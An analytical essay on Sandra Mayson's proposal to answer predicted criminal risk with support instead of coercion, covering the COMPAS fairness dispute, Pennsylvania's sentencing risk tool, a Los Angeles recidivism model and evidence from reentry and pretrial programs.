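# Sandra Mayson's proposal to respond to predicted risk with support, not punishment

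## Why Mayson would meet predicted risk with support

In criminal justice, a risk assessment is an estimate, usually statistical, of how likely a person is to commit a crime, be arrested or miss a court date if no one intervenes. American parole boards have used such estimates since the 1930s. By the late 2010s, their use had spread to almost every stage of a case, from policing and bail to sentencing and probation. Most tools are checklists that add up points for facts such as age and past convictions, though newer ones use machine learning.

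Sandra Mayson, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks these tools have exposed a problem that existed long before them. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, a 2019 Yale Law Journal article, she argues that any prediction of crime, whether by a judge or an algorithm, will carry past racial inequality into the future. She would keep using prediction but predict fewer things, and she would change what happens to people rated high-risk. They usually face a coercive response, such as detention, electronic monitoring or some other restriction. Mayson wants the default to be a supportive response, such as help with housing, work or treatment, or a reminder of a court date.

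### The quarrel over COMPAS

Mayson opens with a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Its reporters had obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them were arrested again within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted every score above 4, whether medium or high, as higher risk.

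Overall accuracy was similar for both races, but the tool more often overestimated risk for Black defendants and underestimated it for white defendants. A false positive is a person rated high-risk for whom the predicted outcome (the event the tool forecasts, here a new arrest) does not occur. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reported a false-positive rate of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. A false negative is a person not rated high-risk for whom the predicted outcome does occur, and the false-negative rate was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants.

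Northpointe, the company that owned COMPAS, answered that its tool was demonstrably neutral. Black and white defendants with a higher-risk rating were rearrested at about the same rate. In ProPublica's own figures, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with that rating were arrested again. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reanalyzed the data in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* and agreed with the company.

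Both camps had their numbers right, as Mayson points out. The conflict comes from the base rate, which is how often the predicted outcome occurs in a group. In ProPublica's table about 51% of the Black defendants had a new arrest within two years, against about 39% of the white defendants. (Those figures are probably too high. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a data-processing error that had pushed the overall rate from 36.2% up to 45.1%. The error had little effect on the false-positive and false-negative rates, so the quarrel survives the correction.)

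Mayson shows the mechanism with two imaginary groups of ten arrestees. In the higher-rate group two people will have a new arrest within the year; in the lower-rate group, one will. A tool flags four people in the higher-rate group and two in the lower-rate group, and half of its flags prove correct in each. It has then wrongly flagged two of the eight people in the higher-rate group who stay clear of arrest, or 25%, but only one of nine in the lower-rate group, or 11%. The general relation is simple algebra. If *p* is a group's base rate, *v* the share of high-risk ratings that prove correct, and *m* the false-negative rate, then

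false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

If *v* and *m* are the same for two groups, the group with the larger *p* must have the larger false-positive rate. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues gave one of the original proofs of this kind of conflict in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Richard Berk and colleagues concluded in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) that unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, "you can't have it all." Mayson has views on which kind of equality a tool should meet, but no choice among them removes the disparity.

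### Prediction as a mirror

On Mayson's account, prediction means finding a pattern in the past and assuming it will continue unless somebody intervenes. Prediction therefore mirrors the past. If police arrested Black people more often than white people in the years that supplied the data, an accurate forecast will show the same disparity in future arrests. Her title adapts the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out." A judge's hunch also projects the past forward, but it draws on anecdote and experience rather than a dataset and reflects the past less clearly than an algorithm does.

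This is why she objects to the usual proposals for reform, many of which would remove race and anything closely linked to it, such as zip code. Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, recalls that police there arrested Black men all the time for trivial things, so a lawyer could infer almost nothing from a Black client's three past arrests, whereas three arrests on a white man's record were a bad sign. A tool that cannot take race into account scores the two men alike, and so overstates the Black man's risk relative to the white man's. Removing inputs also cannot cure the disparity while the predicted outcome itself tracks race, because any fact that predicts the outcome well will track race too, and a tool without such facts cannot predict the outcome well.

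Equalizing results by race has a different problem. To equalize false-positive rates, a designer would probably need separate cut-offs, such as a 15% chance of rearrest for white defendants and 25% for Black defendants. Someone with a 20% chance would then count as high-risk if white but not if Black. Mayson thinks such a tool no longer assesses risk, even if it is still called risk assessment. If the worry is that skewed policing has corrupted the arrest data, she would rather stop predicting arrest than adjust the numbers, because nobody knows how large the skew is.

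In 2018 more than a hundred civil rights organizations urged courts to stop using algorithms pretrial, that is, between arrest and the end of a case. Mayson objects that judges would go on predicting the same events from much the same facts, and nobody could inspect how they did it. Some evidence suggests that people do reproduce the racial pattern found in algorithmic predictions. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid paid online workers to make forecasts for defendants in the Broward County data. The workers were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%, according to the AI Incident Database, and their errors leaned the same way by race. But online workers are not judges, and the result counts against COMPAS at least as much as it supports Mayson's argument. Mayson concedes that the case for the greater accuracy of algorithms is not conclusive. Her point about visibility is stronger, since an auditor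 can run ten thousand cases through a formula and cannot do that with a judge.

But a person could object to predictions by judges as well as by software. Mayson lists several reasons for courts to stop predicting risk entirely, including Bernard Harcourt's argument that the racial effects of prediction may compound over time, but she puts them outside her scope. She works with risk because she thinks a return to a system concerned only with guilt is "very unlikely to occur." That is a political forecast, and the article offers little to persuade someone who thinks unlikely reforms are still worth demanding.

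### From a forecast to an offer of help

A forecast of this sort describes what will happen if nothing changes, but it doesn't determine what anyone should do about it. Mayson's positive argument starts from this point.

Mayson first separates risk from blame. Blame is a moral judgment about choices a person has freely made, while risk is an empirical estimate of a future event. The estimate does not depend on why a person is risky, so a victim of circumstances may be as risky as a ruthless manipulator. Punishment requires blame because it expresses condemnation and inflicts suffering on purpose. An estimate of what a person might do does not establish blame, so risk by itself never justifies punishment.

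Judges who detain a defendant as dangerous before trial usually claim to be preventing harm, not punishing, and Mayson accepts that a high enough risk can justify prevention. The distinction between punishment and prevention therefore does not rule out detention, but it changes the test for it. Nobody can defend restraining a high-risk person on the ground that he deserves it. The restraint has to do more good than harm, including the harm to him.

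Mayson doubts that it usually passes. Arrests and some kinds of crime are concentrated in marginalized communities, and where rates of offending do differ by race, she attributes the difference to segregation and a lack of resources and opportunity, not to anything innate. Many of the most disadvantaged people will therefore rank near the top in predicted risk. Restraining them adds to the disadvantage that partly explains their risk, and so worsens the conditions that produce crime.

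The evidence that restraint works is also thin. Detention prevents crime outside the jail while it lasts, but it is very expensive, does not stop crime inside, and may cause more crime later. Paul Heaton and colleagues, whom Mayson cites, found that pretrial detention in misdemeanor cases made new charges within eighteen months more likely. Mayson finds only weak evidence that GPS monitoring deters crime, and most of the robust studies of sex-offender registries suggest that they may do more harm than good. In *Research roundup*, a later review for the Prison Policy Initiative, an advocacy group, Nam-Sonenstein (2024) concluded that jail before trial worsens both crime and court attendance, starting with the first day.

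So Mayson would have officials ask a high-risk person what he needs. The answer might be a place to live, job training, counseling, drug treatment or the return of a suspended driver's license. Courts could also reduce both missed hearings and pretrial arrests by deciding cases faster, if only because there would be less time for either.

Support would also change how an error affects the defendant. A Black defendant wrongly rated high-risk now stands to lose his liberty, but under Mayson's scheme he would be offered help he did not need. She even calls a higher false-positive rate "an asset" where a high rating brings support. That is true only if the help is unconditional, because reporting duties and penalties for missed appointments would make a false positive a burden again.

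The weakest part of the argument is the evidence. Mayson says that very little research compares ways to reduce serious crime by particular individuals, and that this gap applies to support as well as restraint. Her most striking figure for support is an estimate by Patrick Sharkey and colleagues that ten more community nonprofits per 100,000 residents lower the murder rate by 9% and the violent crime rate by 6%. This is encouraging about social provision in general, but it concerns whole communities and does not show that a caseworker can change what one high-risk defendant does next. As it stands, the article's case for a supportive default is therefore closer to a tie-break. When neither response has good evidence behind it, the tie-break favors the one that does less damage if it fails. That rule seems sensible in ordinary cases but poor where failure might mean a death.

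Mayson would still allow a fair amount of coercion. Courts may punish people for crimes they have committed. Before trial, they may also detain the few people who pose an acute threat to an identifiable person or group. In the 2021 essay *Virtually No One Is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, Mayson and the economist and legal scholar Megan Stevenson keep that exception and say such cases should be "few and far between."

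### The objections Mayson expects

Mayson objects to restraint because it adds to the disadvantage that produces crime. This objection might seem to rule out punishment too, and so require emptying the prisons. She replies that punishment has purposes of its own, retribution and public condemnation, which can justify coercion that weighing consequences would not. Risk management aims only to reduce harm while doing as little damage as possible, so the damage that restraint does counts in full.

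That should satisfy anyone who believes in retribution. It is less convincing for people who emphasize the social causes of crime, such as Anders Kaye, whom Mayson cites. Kaye argues that risk assessment will make those causes so plain that people will turn against retribution itself. Punishing and managing risk are also harder to separate at sentencing, where a judge considers both in the same hearing. Mayson allows that risk may be a proper factor in choosing among the punishments a person deserves. A judge could then pick the longer of two deserved sentences because of a high risk rating, which would still be a coercive response to risk.

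Another objection is that the proposal is dangerously naive, because some people will do serious harm unless they are jailed. Mayson answers that there is an exception for acute threats, and that in ordinary cases support has as much promise as electronic monitoring. This is a good reply to those who favor monitoring, but only a partial reply to those who favor detention, since nobody disputes that jail stops people from committing crimes in the community. The hard cases are defendants between these groups, who have a substantial chance of violence but no particular target. For them Mayson needs to show that the harm of jail outweighs the crime it prevents, and the 2019 article only sketches that calculation.

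Stevenson and Mayson (2022) carried it out three years later in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*. They concluded that even short spells in jail do such grave harm that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify them. They also found that no existing tool can identify the people who pose such a risk. This strengthens the reply considerably, but it also means courts will have to identify the acute cases by other means, presumably from specific facts such as a threat against a named person. The decisions that matter most would then depend again on judges' own assessments of risk, which Mayson calls the cloudy mirror.

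Another argument is about consistency. In *Dangerous Defendants*, Mayson (2018) argued that no clear constitutional, moral or practical line separates a defendant from an equally dangerous person who has not been charged. Ball (2020), in *The Peter Parker Problem*, points out that if risk to the public justifies detaining people after an arrest, it should also justify detaining similarly risky people in the wider community. Most people would object to that, so they should also hesitate to detain defendants for the same reason.

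Mayson last anticipates the complaint that support coddles criminals. She answers that helping a person because of what he might do does not reduce the state's power to punish him for what he did. That is right in principle, but it does not answer a different objection, which her own 2018 article strengthens. If defendants and non-defendants of equal risk deserve equal treatment, then a defendant's equally risky neighbor who has not been arrested has as good a claim to the job placement and the apartment. Mayson partly answers this objection by endorsing Tim Goddard and Randolph Myers's suggestion that risk data could steer investment in schools, jobs and housing toward whole neighborhoods. But help that begins with a defendant's score still reaches people only after they have been arrested.

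### Older ideas behind the proposal

Mayson says that a supportive response to risk is not an original idea, and she credits three sources for it. One is the least-restrictive-means principle, which already appears in much American law. Federal judges must impose a sentence "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" for its purposes, and the American Bar Association's standards tell judges to set the least restrictive conditions of release that will reasonably ensure that defendants return to court and the public stays safe. An offer of help restricts a person less than an ankle monitor does, so Mayson infers that help should come first. That follows only if help is adequate to the purpose, because the principle ranks only adequate measures. A court that doubts help will be adequate can therefore reject it without violating the principle.

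The other two sources are theories of rehabilitation. The risk-needs-responsivity model matches a program's intensity to a person's risk, targets the needs that drive his offending ("criminogenic" needs), and fits the method to how he learns. Under this model, a high score is a reason to offer more treatment, which is very close to what Mayson wants. The newer Good Lives Model, which she takes from the psychologist Tony Ward and colleagues, starts from the life a person wants to lead. Its practitioners look for obstacles to that life, in him or his circumstances, and help him build the strengths and resources to overcome them. The first model would treat unemployment as a cause of reoffending to correct, while the Good Lives Model would treat it as an obstacle to something the person values.

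Mayson has little preference about which vocabulary a court adopts, because she reads all three as justifying, and arguably requiring, support as the default. Her own contribution is the argument about race. She shares the rationale of the rehabilitation models, that support may reduce crime, and adds that it would prevent much of the harm from a racial disparity that no redesign of the tool can remove.

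### Reading the disparity for its cause

Mayson also suggests a use for algorithms that requires no decision about any individual. Because algorithms faithfully reproduce the inequality in their data, researchers can run them "in reverse," as a diagnostic. They audit a tool's ratings by race and try to trace the source of any disparity they find.

Sometimes the tool is less accurate for one group. Melissa Hamilton found this for Hispanic defendants in the Broward County data that ProPublica used. If the cause is poor or scanty records, the remedy is better data. Another possible cause is that a particular fact predicts differently by race. Richard Berk and others have found that past misdemeanor convictions predict serious arrest less well for people of color than for white people. Mayson takes such a result as a sign that police and prosecutors have pursued minor offenses more heavily in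 Black communities, and as a reason to change how they work.

In other cases the tool is equally accurate for both groups but the base rates differ, as they did for Black and white defendants in Broward County. The difference could arise because the records miss more rearrests in one group than in the other. Skewed enforcement could also cause it, and then officials should reform the policing and reconsider whether the outcome is worth predicting. Or people in one group may actually be committing more of some crime, and Mayson wants policymakers to know this so they can direct help at the causes.

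Skewed enforcement and a real difference in offending both appear in arrest data as a higher base rate, so auditors of the algorithm cannot tell them apart without outside evidence. Mayson admits that separating them will not always be possible. Such evidence exists for marijuana. Black and white Americans use it at about the same rate, but police have arrested Black users far more often. The two causes are harder to separate for violent crime. Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp attribute the racial gap in arrests for violence to differences in offending. Mayson takes no position, saying she has neither the data nor the expertise to judge.

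## Choosing what to predict and which errors matter, in Pennsylvania and Los Angeles

If a forecast can only repeat the past, a lot depends on which past event the designers choose. Most American tools forecast any new arrest, so an arrest for loitering counts as much as one for armed robbery. Designers use arrests because nobody has a full record of who commits crimes. In 2017, police made an arrest in only about 46% of the violent offenses they knew of and 18% of the property offenses.

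Mayson wants courts to stop predicting "any arrest." She borrows her objection from the law of evidence, which lets a judge exclude a fact that would prejudice a jury more than inform it. The average arrest is for an offense too minor to reveal much about danger. And where police arrest Black people disproportionately, a high score may mean only that officers will probably arrest the person again.

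Mayson would rather predict serious or violent crime, though she admits that neither category is clearly defined. Violent crime might or might not include burglary, a bar fight or drunk driving. Whether violence should come first is also debatable, since financial crime does serious harm too, and white men commit a disproportionate share of large-scale financial crime. Mayson thinks officials should settle such questions as matters of law and policy, but at present the answers tend to depend on which data are easiest to get.

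Narrowing the predicted outcome might not shrink the racial gap in ratings and could widen it. Black Americans' arrest rate for a set of common misdemeanors has stayed near 1.7 times the white rate since 1980, but their arrest rate for murder and robbery was about seven times the white rate in 2017. Narrowing does give Mayson a rating that concerns a harm worth preventing. Even then, arrests for violence are an imperfect record of violence. If white communities report domestic violence less often, for example, arrests will understate how much of it occurs there.

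When the records are too distorted to use, or the crime is too rare to forecast, Mayson would have officials give up the prediction and any coercion based on it. The rule also covers judges' hunches. The crimes people most want to prevent are mostly rare, so courts that followed the rule might have to do without the forecasts they most want.

### Pennsylvania's search for a usable prediction

Pennsylvania was less free to abandon risk assessment, because a 2010 state law ordered the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing to adopt a risk tool for judges. The Commission built one scale to predict any new offense and another to predict crimes against a person. According to its *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019), slightly under 5% of the people in its data went on to commit a crime against a person, and the scale for those crimes produced an unacceptable number of false positives.

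An example shows why rare events cause this trouble. Suppose 5 people in 100 will commit a violent crime, and a tool correctly flags four of them while wrongly flagging only a fifth of the other 95. It flags 23 people in total, 19 of them wrongly.

The Commission voted to stop rating anyone high-risk for such crimes, and Mayson credits it with recognizing that it could not predict violence well enough to give judges a score. In 2019, after a team of Carnegie Mellon students reviewed the tool, the Commission dropped the violence scale altogether but kept the scale for any new offense. Mayson had warned against this substitution, in which officials predict a more common event because they cannot predict the one they care about.

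The Commission did somewhat improve the outcome it chose to predict. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, reports that it switched from rearrest to reconviction after witnesses testified that arrests reflect racial profiling. The new definition counted a person as reoffending only if a felony or misdemeanor arrest within three years led to a conviction, but each of those convictions still began with a police decision about whom to arrest.

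The Carnegie Mellon students also thought the remaining scale should be used only to identify low-risk people. They found that 48% of those it rated high-risk did not reoffend, whereas only 16% of those it rated low-risk reoffended. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing replied that these figures were incomplete. In a table that divided 45,852 people into roughly equal halves by score, 77% of the people who reoffended were in the upper half and 64% of those who did not were in the lower half.

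An official who wants to know what share of future offenders the tool would identify needs the 77% figure, but a judge deciding one defendant's case needs to know how often a high rating proves correct, which was 52% in the same table. The Commission kept the high-risk category but raised its cut-off from 10 points to 12 on an 18-point scale, which reduced the share of people in the category from about 16% to under 5%.

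The Commission held five public hearings on the tool in December 2018, and Pruss counts more than 100 testimonies between 2017 and 2019, which were overwhelmingly negative. Civil liberties and community groups called the tool racist, while county probation chiefs objected to the extra work. The Pennsylvania Bar Association's delegates voted unanimously to recommend that the Commission reject it. The association also pointed out that judges did not need to see the ratings if the aim was to give them fuller reports on defendants.

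The Commission took up this suggestion in its July 2019 proposal, which removed the scores and risk labels from the form that judges receive. For anyone rated low-risk or high-risk, the form would carry only a note recommending a report on the person's risks and needs. The report might identify a low-risk defendant as a candidate for diversion, or a high-risk one as a candidate for a program that combined supervision with treatment. This was much closer to what Mayson wants, because a high rating would now lead to an inquiry into what the person needed. But an inquiry does not itself provide help, and the proposal left open whether the state would pay for the reports.

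WITF's *Almost 10 years in, Pa. commission struggles to agree on sentencing reforms* (2019) reported that the Commission was still deadlocked that August and that its vice-chair was anxious to "put this to bed." By late September the Commission had adopted the tool, and courts began using it in July 2020. The final version prints "Additional Information" for low-risk and high-risk defendants and "NA" for everyone else.

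### What the judges did with it

Judges mostly ignored the tool. Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties, along with three probation officers and four current or former Commission staff. Only two of the judges said they consulted the tool regularly, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected the decision to order a report. The Commission's analysis also found no change in how often judges ordered reports.

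Pruss approached 86 judges and interviewed 15, which is a small sample. But she thinks those who agreed to talk probably knew more about risk tools than their colleagues, so judges overall may use the tools even less than the ones she interviewed.

Most of the judges had no use for the recommendation, and distrust of algorithms was a secondary reason for not using it. They already had fixed habits about ordering reports, and in Philadelphia and Allegheny, the two most populous counties, the reports contained little that a judge could not learn by talking to the defendant. Some judges did not know where on the form to look. One did not believe that the tool was in use in the county and called a supervising judge during the interview to check. The Commission had planned six months of training, but staff told Pruss that the start of the pandemic derailed it.

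Some judges also worried that following the recommendation could keep defendants in jail longer. A report can take 60 days or longer, and a low-risk defendant with a minor charge might spend that time in jail, even though the recommendation was meant to find people for lighter sentences. One judge refused to make anyone "sit 8 more weeks in jail" because of a computer program.

Mayson's article sets aside questions of implementation, which mattered a great deal in Pennsylvania. Years of criticism improved the tool there by removing the parts most likely to hurt defendants. Whether the rest helped depended on judges wanting a report, probation offices having time to write it, and the report containing something useful.

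The tool is still in force. The Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards*, current through November 2024, direct courts to use it to identify cases that need more information. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Risk Assessment* page still listed it in September 2026.

### Three tests of accuracy

Suppose a state has found an outcome worth predicting and records that fairly represent it. Mayson then asks three things of a tool.

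The most basic rule is to use a single threshold, so that people with the same estimated risk get the same rating, whatever their race. This excludes the separate cut-offs by race that Mayson rejects.

The rule does not forbid designers from considering race when they estimate risk, and doing so may make the estimate more accurate. Pennsylvania faced a similar choice about sex, and the Commission kept it in the formula. In the state's data, 35% of men and 26% of women reoffended. Under the earlier cut-offs, removing sex would have raised the share of women rated high-risk from 7.9% to 14%, and more of those ratings would have been wrong.

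Mayson also wants predictive parity, which means that a given rating proves correct equally often for each race. COMPAS's owner claimed this equality for its tool. Predictive parity is usually compatible with using a single threshold for everyone, but broad risk categories can make the two conflict. For example, a tool might rate anyone with a risk above 20% as "high-risk." If most of the people it flags in one group have a risk near 40%, and most of those in another group have a risk near 25%, its high-risk ratings will prove correct more often in the first group, even though the threshold is the same for both. Reporting narrower bands of risk would reduce the problem.

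Her remaining requirement is that the tool rank people equally well within each race. The usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen person for whom the predicted outcome occurred than to a randomly chosen person for whom it did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A tool with a much lower AUC for Hispanic defendants, for example, would rank them less reliably, whatever its overall accuracy.

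All of these tests concern what a score means and how well it sorts people. None limits how many people the tool may overlook, which is a serious gap if a high rating brings help.

### When the costly error is a missed person

Mayson claims that false positives become an asset under a supportive system, and she is right about the people who receive help they don't need. But the tool's mistakes would then harm the false negatives, who would go without help they do need. In Broward County, among defendants who were later arrested again, COMPAS was more likely to miss white defendants than Black ones. If a high rating had brought a job placement, those white defendants would have been more likely to go without one.

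The appendix to Mayson's article gives an example with equal error rates. Per 1,000 juveniles, 140 Black and 40 white juveniles are arrested again. A tool that misses 80% of them in each group fails to flag 112 Black and 32 white juveniles. Mayson uses this example to argue against proposals to equalize error rates, because equal rates can still leave one community with many more errors.

If a flag leads to a counselor or a place in a training program, the 112 and the 32 are the young people who go without that help, and the tool has reached only 28 and 8 of those it was meant to identify. This reading is an illustration, since Mayson does not use her figures to evaluate support.

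If a program has enough money, officials can lower the cut-off and offer help to many more people, and the extra false positives do little harm. If the number of places is fixed, each place given to somebody who would have stayed out of trouble anyway is unavailable to somebody who would not have. Whether false positives are an asset therefore depends on the budget, and most programs of this kind have small budgets.

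### Choosing 150 people in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles City Attorney's Office, which handles misdemeanor cases, faced this kind of limit on resources. A new unit wanted to offer repeat defendants social services instead of ordinary sentences, for instance through diversion or a conditional plea. But prosecutors had very little time between a booking and a decision, and some records were on paper. The unit therefore had to research people's histories and draft plans before they were booked again, and it could do this for only a small fraction of them.

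In *Predictive Fairness to Reduce Misdemeanor Recidivism Through Social Service Interventions* (2020), Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues describe the model they built with the office to choose those people. They linked about 2.5 million cases from 1995–2017 to about 1.5 million people, then focused on the 415,614 with more than one earlier case or booking. The model estimated each person's chance of a new jail booking or City Attorney case within six months. Age, the number of recent cases and the time since the last one were among the most useful predictors.

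In the first half of 2017, 4.4% of the whole group returned, compared with 109 (73%) of the 150 people with the highest scores. The team then made a forecast for the second half of the year and checked it against records received in 2018. This time 104 of the 150 returned. This result is more convincing than the first, because information about the outcome could not have slipped into the model.

A new booking or case is very close to the "any arrest" that Mayson rejects. Rodolfa and colleagues cite her work and agree that it is a poor measure of crime, but they argue that it suits their purpose because they are not trying to measure crime. A plan takes effect only if the person has another case, so a return to the office is the event the unit has to prepare for. Pennsylvania, by contrast, used a new conviction as a proxy for danger to the public.

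That seems right, though uneven policing still affects who benefits. Someone the police often arrest is more likely to get a plan than someone with the same addiction whom they leave alone. The list would also be dangerous if another agency used it to decide whom to watch or charge. Rodolfa and colleagues recognize this risk and say they worked with the organizations involved to prevent it.

The design also makes false positives matter less than Mayson's account would suggest. If a person on the list never returns, the plan stays in a file. The staff have wasted some effort, but the person has been neither restricted nor helped.

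For this reason the team judged fairness by recall, the share of people who returned that the model had identified. Recall is one minus the false-negative rate, but it is easier to work with when a program is tiny. The model's top 150 included 109 of the 18,374 people who returned, so overall recall was about 0.6%. Recall was 0.66% for white people and 0.81% for the group with the highest figure. The matching false-negative rates, 99.34% and 99.19%, look almost identical, even though people in the second group who returned were nearly a quarter more likely to have been selected.

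Taking the 150 highest scores gave Black and white people similar recall but Hispanic people much lower recall. To correct this, Rodolfa and colleagues ranked people separately within each racial or ethnic group and chose how far down each list to go. They offered the office two targets. The first, equal recall, would give people who were going to return the same chance of a plan in every group. The second set recall in proportion to each group's base rate, so groups with higher rates of return would have a larger share of their returners on the list. They hoped the second target would narrow the existing gaps over time, which equal recall would not be expected to do.

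Either target breaks the single-threshold rule, so a Hispanic person could get a plan while a white or Black person with a slightly higher score did not. The team replies that choosing a fairer but less accurate model always passes over someone the more accurate model would have helped, and that separate thresholds only make this trade-off visible. This is a good answer to the charge of unfairness, but a weaker one to Mayson's objection that a rating that varies by race no longer reflects risk.

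The office could satisfy both by keeping one accurate score for everyone and treating the choice of 150 people as a separate decision about how to distribute help. Mayson says that racial disparity should be addressed in the response to risk, not in its measurement. On that view, the Los Angeles thresholds are part of the response. They might still face a legal challenge because the decision would explicitly depend on race, and Rodolfa and colleagues note that legal scholars disagree about whether such adjustments are lawful.

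With the list held at 150 people, either target slightly reduced precision, the share of selected people who returned, from 72.7% to 70.7%, or three fewer correct choices. Avoiding this tradeoff by adding people from underrepresented groups would have required a list of 218 for equal recall or 228 for the proportional version, about 50% more work.

The choice of target had more effect on who got the places. With 150 places, equal recall would have selected fewer Black people than the unadjusted list did. The proportional target would have selected about the same number of Black people as the unadjusted list and many more Hispanic people. The equal-recall result gives some support to Mayson's warning that equalizing a statistic may not help the group that reformers have in mind. Neither target could have done much to reduce disparities across the city while the program reached fewer than one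 in a hundred of the people who returned.

When Rodolfa and colleagues published their paper in January 2020, the office was implementing the system internally and still exploring how to use the model in its daily work. They assumed that a prepared plan would help people leave the criminal justice system for good, and they wanted the office to test that assumption regularly. The 109 correct choices show that the unit could have had plans ready for people who were about to return, but the paper evaluates only the forecasts and reports no outcomes for anyone who received a plan.

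## Whether support lowers risk, in Philadelphia, New York and Chicago

Mayson looks to programs that were already running when she wrote for evidence on whether support lowers risk, since an accurate forecast does not show that help would change the outcome. Her main example is Supervision to Aid Reentry (STAR), a federal reentry court in Philadelphia. Reentry courts supervise and help people returning from prison, with a judge closely involved. Judges L. Felipe Restrepo and Timothy Rice ran STAR, and Mayson discloses that she volunteered there as Restrepo's law clerk.

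Unlike most reentry courts, STAR deliberately takes people rated medium or high risk, and it focuses mainly on violent crime. Restrepo and Rice write in their *Annual Report* (2021) that probation officers identify candidates before release and ask whether they want to join. The program excludes low-risk people, who gain little from such close attention, and people with serious addiction or mental illness, who need specialists. Participants meet a judge as a group every two weeks. They graduate after 52 weeks of following the rules, not counting any week in which they break them.

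At each session the judge asks how the court can help. Law students deal with old traffic fines and suspended licenses, and psychologists from Drexel University offer cognitive behavioral therapy, which trains people to notice and change the thinking that gets them into trouble. By 2021 volunteer lawyers had filed 281 requests to clear acquittals and dismissed charges from the records of 45 participants. The city's housing authority had provided rent vouchers for only 17 participants.

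Mayson acknowledges that STAR has sanctions but says its "overwhelming emphasis is on support." Sanctions were still common. Taylor's *Program Evaluation of the Federal Reentry Court* (2018) compared the first 200 participants with similar people under ordinary supervision. In the 18 months after release, 71.5% of the STAR group received at least one sanction, most often a verbal reprimand, and 22.5% spent time in confinement, compared with 63.5% and 15.5% of the comparison group. Neither difference was statistically significant. STAR therefore added a lot of help to ordinary supervision but did not make it noticeably less coercive.

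### What STAR changed

Mayson reports that over eleven years, 9% of STAR's graduates and 15% of all its participants had a new arrest or lost their parole, compared with 35.8% of similar people outside the program. The figure for graduates is weak evidence because graduating requires a year of compliance, which screens out many of the people who get into trouble.

The figure for all participants is better, but they had all chosen to join. Someone who agrees to attend court every two weeks for a year may already be more determined to stay out of prison than someone who refuses. The U.S. Probation Office's *STAR Program Overview* describes a pilot in which the people who declined became the control group, so any such difference would affect the comparison. Random assignment avoids this problem because chance determines who gets the offer.

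Taylor, a criminologist at La Salle University, did not have random assignment but found a better comparison group. For each of the first 265 participants, she used probation records to pick someone of the same sex, age band and risk score who had left prison at about the same time. She could not match people on their original offense, sentence length or motivation.

| Within 18 months of release | STAR | Comparison group |
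|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 25.3% | 27.9% |
| New arrest for a violent offense | 7.5% | 10.6% |
| Supervision revoked | 5.3% | 12.8% |
| Employed at the end | 70.7% | 51.2% |

Only the differences in revocation and employment were statistically significant. After adjusting for age and risk score, Taylor still found no effect on arrests.

Her arrest figure is also hard to reconcile with the court's own numbers. It amounts to about 67 of 265 people within 18 months, whereas Restrepo and Rice list only 21 arrests among 401 participants over fourteen years. Presumably they recorded only some arrests, such as those that ended a person's time in the program. They list another 59 people whose supervision was revoked, for a total of 19.9%. They compare this total with a rate of 29.2% for similar people, but the 29.2% counts only revocations.

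Revocations did fall, but this may have been because participants broke fewer rules or because the court responded to the same behavior with a curfew or a reprimand where another judge would have sent the person back to prison. Either way, participants were more likely to stay out of prison and have a job, and there was no sign of extra arrests. Those results are a good reason to run the program, but they don't show that support made people less likely to commit crimes.

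STAR has not been tested in a randomized experiment, but the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, ran one on reentry teams in five other districts starting in 2011. *Judge-Involved Supervision Programs in the Federal System* (Vance 2017) summarizes the results. People leaving prison were randomly assigned to a reentry team led by a judge, a similar team led by a probation officer, or ordinary supervision. The study found no significant difference in revocations after 24 months or in felony arrests after 30 months, and the teams led by judges did no better than those led by probation officers.

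This was a weak test of the idea, because about 60% of the people offered a place refused it and no district used the full model. But those who refused did about as well as those who took part. The Center's researchers also doubted that a fuller version would have reduced revocations, because closer supervision would probably have uncovered more violations.

The most encouraging trial of a reentry court comes from Harlem, another of Mayson's examples. The summary in the federal Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Coming Home to Harlem* (2015) covers 504 people on parole, 213 in the reentry court and 291 on traditional parole. Within 18 months, 51% of the reentry court group and 56% of the traditional parole group had a new arrest. The difference in reconvictions was clearer, at 29% against 37%. The Center for Justice Innovation (2015), a nonprofit that lists the court among its programs, also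 reports reductions of 60% in felony reconvictions and 45% in revocations.

The Harlem reentry court is evidence that such courts can reduce reoffending, but it combined services with close judicial oversight and graduated sanctions. Other reentry courts do the same. Cissner (2018), in *Reentry Court Research*, found that seven courts set up under the federal Second Chance Act differed in effectiveness. The most successful had more consistent treatment and broader services, but also intensive supervision and more frequent use of praise, incentives and sanctions. These comparisons can't establish how well the services would have worked without the supervision and sanctions.

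### New York's alternative to bail

New York City's Supervised Release program, which nonprofit organizations run for people awaiting trial, comes closer to support without threats. Caseworkers remind defendants of court dates, check in with them and refer them to services they are free to decline. The city expanded the program to all five boroughs in 2016 after several pilots.

Mayson calls the early results promising. Between July and September 2018, court appearance rates ranged from 85% to 92% across New York's boroughs, and at least 90% of participants in each borough avoided a felony rearrest. These figures have no comparison group, and the program at that time excluded people charged with violent felonies and people rated at high risk of a new felony arrest. Many participants might have done just as well without the program.

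Skemer, Redcross and Bloom (2020), of the research organization MDRC, tested this in *Pursuing Pretrial Justice Through an Alternative to Bail* by using the program's cutoff on a risk score. Defendants just on either side of the cutoff were nearly alike, but only the lower-risk group could enter the program, so a sudden difference in their outcomes probably came from the program. The estimates therefore apply best to the riskiest defendants whom the program would accept.

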